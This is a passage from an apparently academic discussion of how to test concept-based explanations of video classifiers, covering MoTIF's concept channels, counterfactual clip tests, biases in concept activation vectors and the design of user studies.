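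These results show that the class depends on certain channels (a channel is the position in the bottleneck that holds one concept's score), but not that a channel detects the concept it is named after. Swapping the labels "bow" and "frown" in a trained MoTIF would leave every number in the table unchanged, because zeroing a channel doesn't involve its name. The manual repairs involve the names slightly more, since a person may choose an edit by reading them. To test whether the names helped, one could give some editors the correct names and others shuffled ones, then compare how many videos each group repairs.

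One of the repairs shows that a concept's name can be misleading. MoTIF labelled a UCF101 clip of someone applying lipstick as "shaving beard", and setting the "barber chair" concept to zero corrected the answer. According to Knab and colleagues, the concept was active because the person was seated. The intervention worked even though the score measured something closer to "sitting".

### Testing what a channel detects

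Finding out what a concept score responds to requires changing the video while keeping the model fixed. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* does this with images, changing features that should be irrelevant to a concept and checking whether its score stays the same. Many of the models tested failed. Margeloiu's heat maps for birds also suggest that scores depend on irrelevant features, since the map for "wing pattern" highlights the whole bird, but the heat-map methods may be at fault.

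For "ball", the test needs four kinds of clip, filmed with the same people in the same place: someone kicking a ball, someone standing next to a ball, someone miming a kick without a ball, and someone standing with no ball. Real clips avoid the traces that editing software leaves when it removes an object. Here are invented scores for one channel:

| | Ball | No ball |
|---|---|---|
| Kick | 0.30 | 0.27 |
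| No kick | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Adding a ball raises the score by 0.03 when there is a kick and 0.02 when there isn't, or 0.025 on average. Adding a kick raises it by 0.08 when there is a ball and 0.07 when there isn't, or 0.075 on average. This channel would respond three times as strongly to a kick as to a ball, so "kick" would be a better name for it.

An easier test uses existing videos. People could mark whether a ball is visible in each of a few hundred windows, and one could then compute how well the score separates windows with a ball from those without. This should be computed within each class, because across classes a channel that detects grass could look like a good ball detector, since football clips have both. Within football clips, grass is nearly always visible, so detecting it wouldn't help separate the windows.

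Neither test shows that the classifier uses the channel, so they complement the interventions. If zeroing the "ball" channel changes the predicted class, and the channel's score follows the ball but not the kick, that is good evidence that the ball mattered.

### Concept activation vectors and their examples

Concept activation vectors depend on names differently, because the examples define the concept and the name only describes those examples. Critics object that the result depends on which examples are chosen, that the vector can mix concepts that occur together, and that someone can manipulate it.

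The first problem is severe with small example sets, such as the 25 to 30 clips per concept in Video-TCAV. When there are fewer clips than numbers in the feature vector, a plane can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even random ones. Perfect separation of the training clips is therefore no evidence that the vector captures the concept, and the vector needs to be tested on clips that weren't used for training.

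The standard reply, introduced by Kim and colleagues, is to repeat the test with new random sets. Saha and colleagues used ten sets and a stricter significance threshold because they tested several concepts. The moving concepts passed and the random ones didn't.

Fresh random sets don't remove a bias in the concept's own examples, and a calculation shows how much that matters when concepts occur together. A simple way to get a concept vector is to subtract the average features of the comparison clips from those of the concept clips. Suppose 90% of the "arm swing" clips come from tennis courts, compared with 10% of the comparison clips. If a is the direction for the arm movement and c the direction for the court, the vector is

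v = a + (0.9 − 0.1) c = a + 0.8 c

Now take a classifier that recognises tennis from the court alone. Moving along a doesn't change its score, but moving along c always raises it. The derivative along v is therefore positive for every tennis video, and "arm swing" gets a TCAV score of 100%. New random clips with the same share of courts would give the same result.

The reply to this objection is relative testing, which separates a concept from related concepts instead of random clips. If 90% of the comparison clips also show courts, the court's contribution cancels and v = a. But if all of them do, v = a − 0.1c, and the TCAV score drops to 0% because it depends only on the sign of the derivative. The same classifier and concept clips can give 100% or 0%, depending on the comparison clips. Relative testing works only if the researcher knows which properties to balance. Reporting the size of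 the derivative would at least show that the 0% score rests on a very small effect.

Saha and colleagues cite attacks by Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge that artificially raise or lower a concept's importance, and they warn that Video-TCAV may be vulnerable too. Heat maps have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to return to them. The weakness matters most when the company being audited also supplies the example clips. An attack through the clips is much harder if the auditor collects them independently and repeats the test with a second set.

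### What people prefer and what they can predict

Knab and colleagues also had eight people, none of them authors, compare two versions of MoTIF's explanations in 24 trials, with three ratings per trial. One version listed eight concepts for the whole video. The other listed four of these plus four local concepts, which are tied to a particular window. Raters preferred the version with local concepts in 55.6% of the 72 ratings and the version without them in 23.6%, and the rest were ties. Scoring a preference for local concepts as 1, the opposite as −1 and a tie as 0 gives an average of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.54.

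So people probably prefer local concepts, though the interval allows for anything from a slight to a strong preference. How much local concepts add depends on the dataset. On UCF101, an average of 92% of a window's top four concepts were also in the top four for the whole video. The average was only 67% on Breakfast, where the videos have several stages.

Raters' preference for an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful, because they can only compare it with the video. If the classifier recognised archery from the grass, a list with "bow" and "shoot" would still look better than one with "grass". DANCE's user studies have the same limitation. People may also like the reference to a particular window because it sounds precise, whether or not that window affected the classifier's prediction.

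One can instead test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers. Participants would study MoTIF's explanations for some videos, then guess the model's answers for new videos, including clips of archery without grass and of grass without archery. A faithful explanation should help them predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which people can often guess just by recognising the action.

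The experiment would need one group that gets no explanations and another that gets the same explanations with the concept names shuffled. If the shuffled names helped as much as the real ones, people would be learning from the pattern of the scores rather than from the concepts. If people predicted mistakes less well with the real names than with no explanation, the names would be misleading, even if people liked them.
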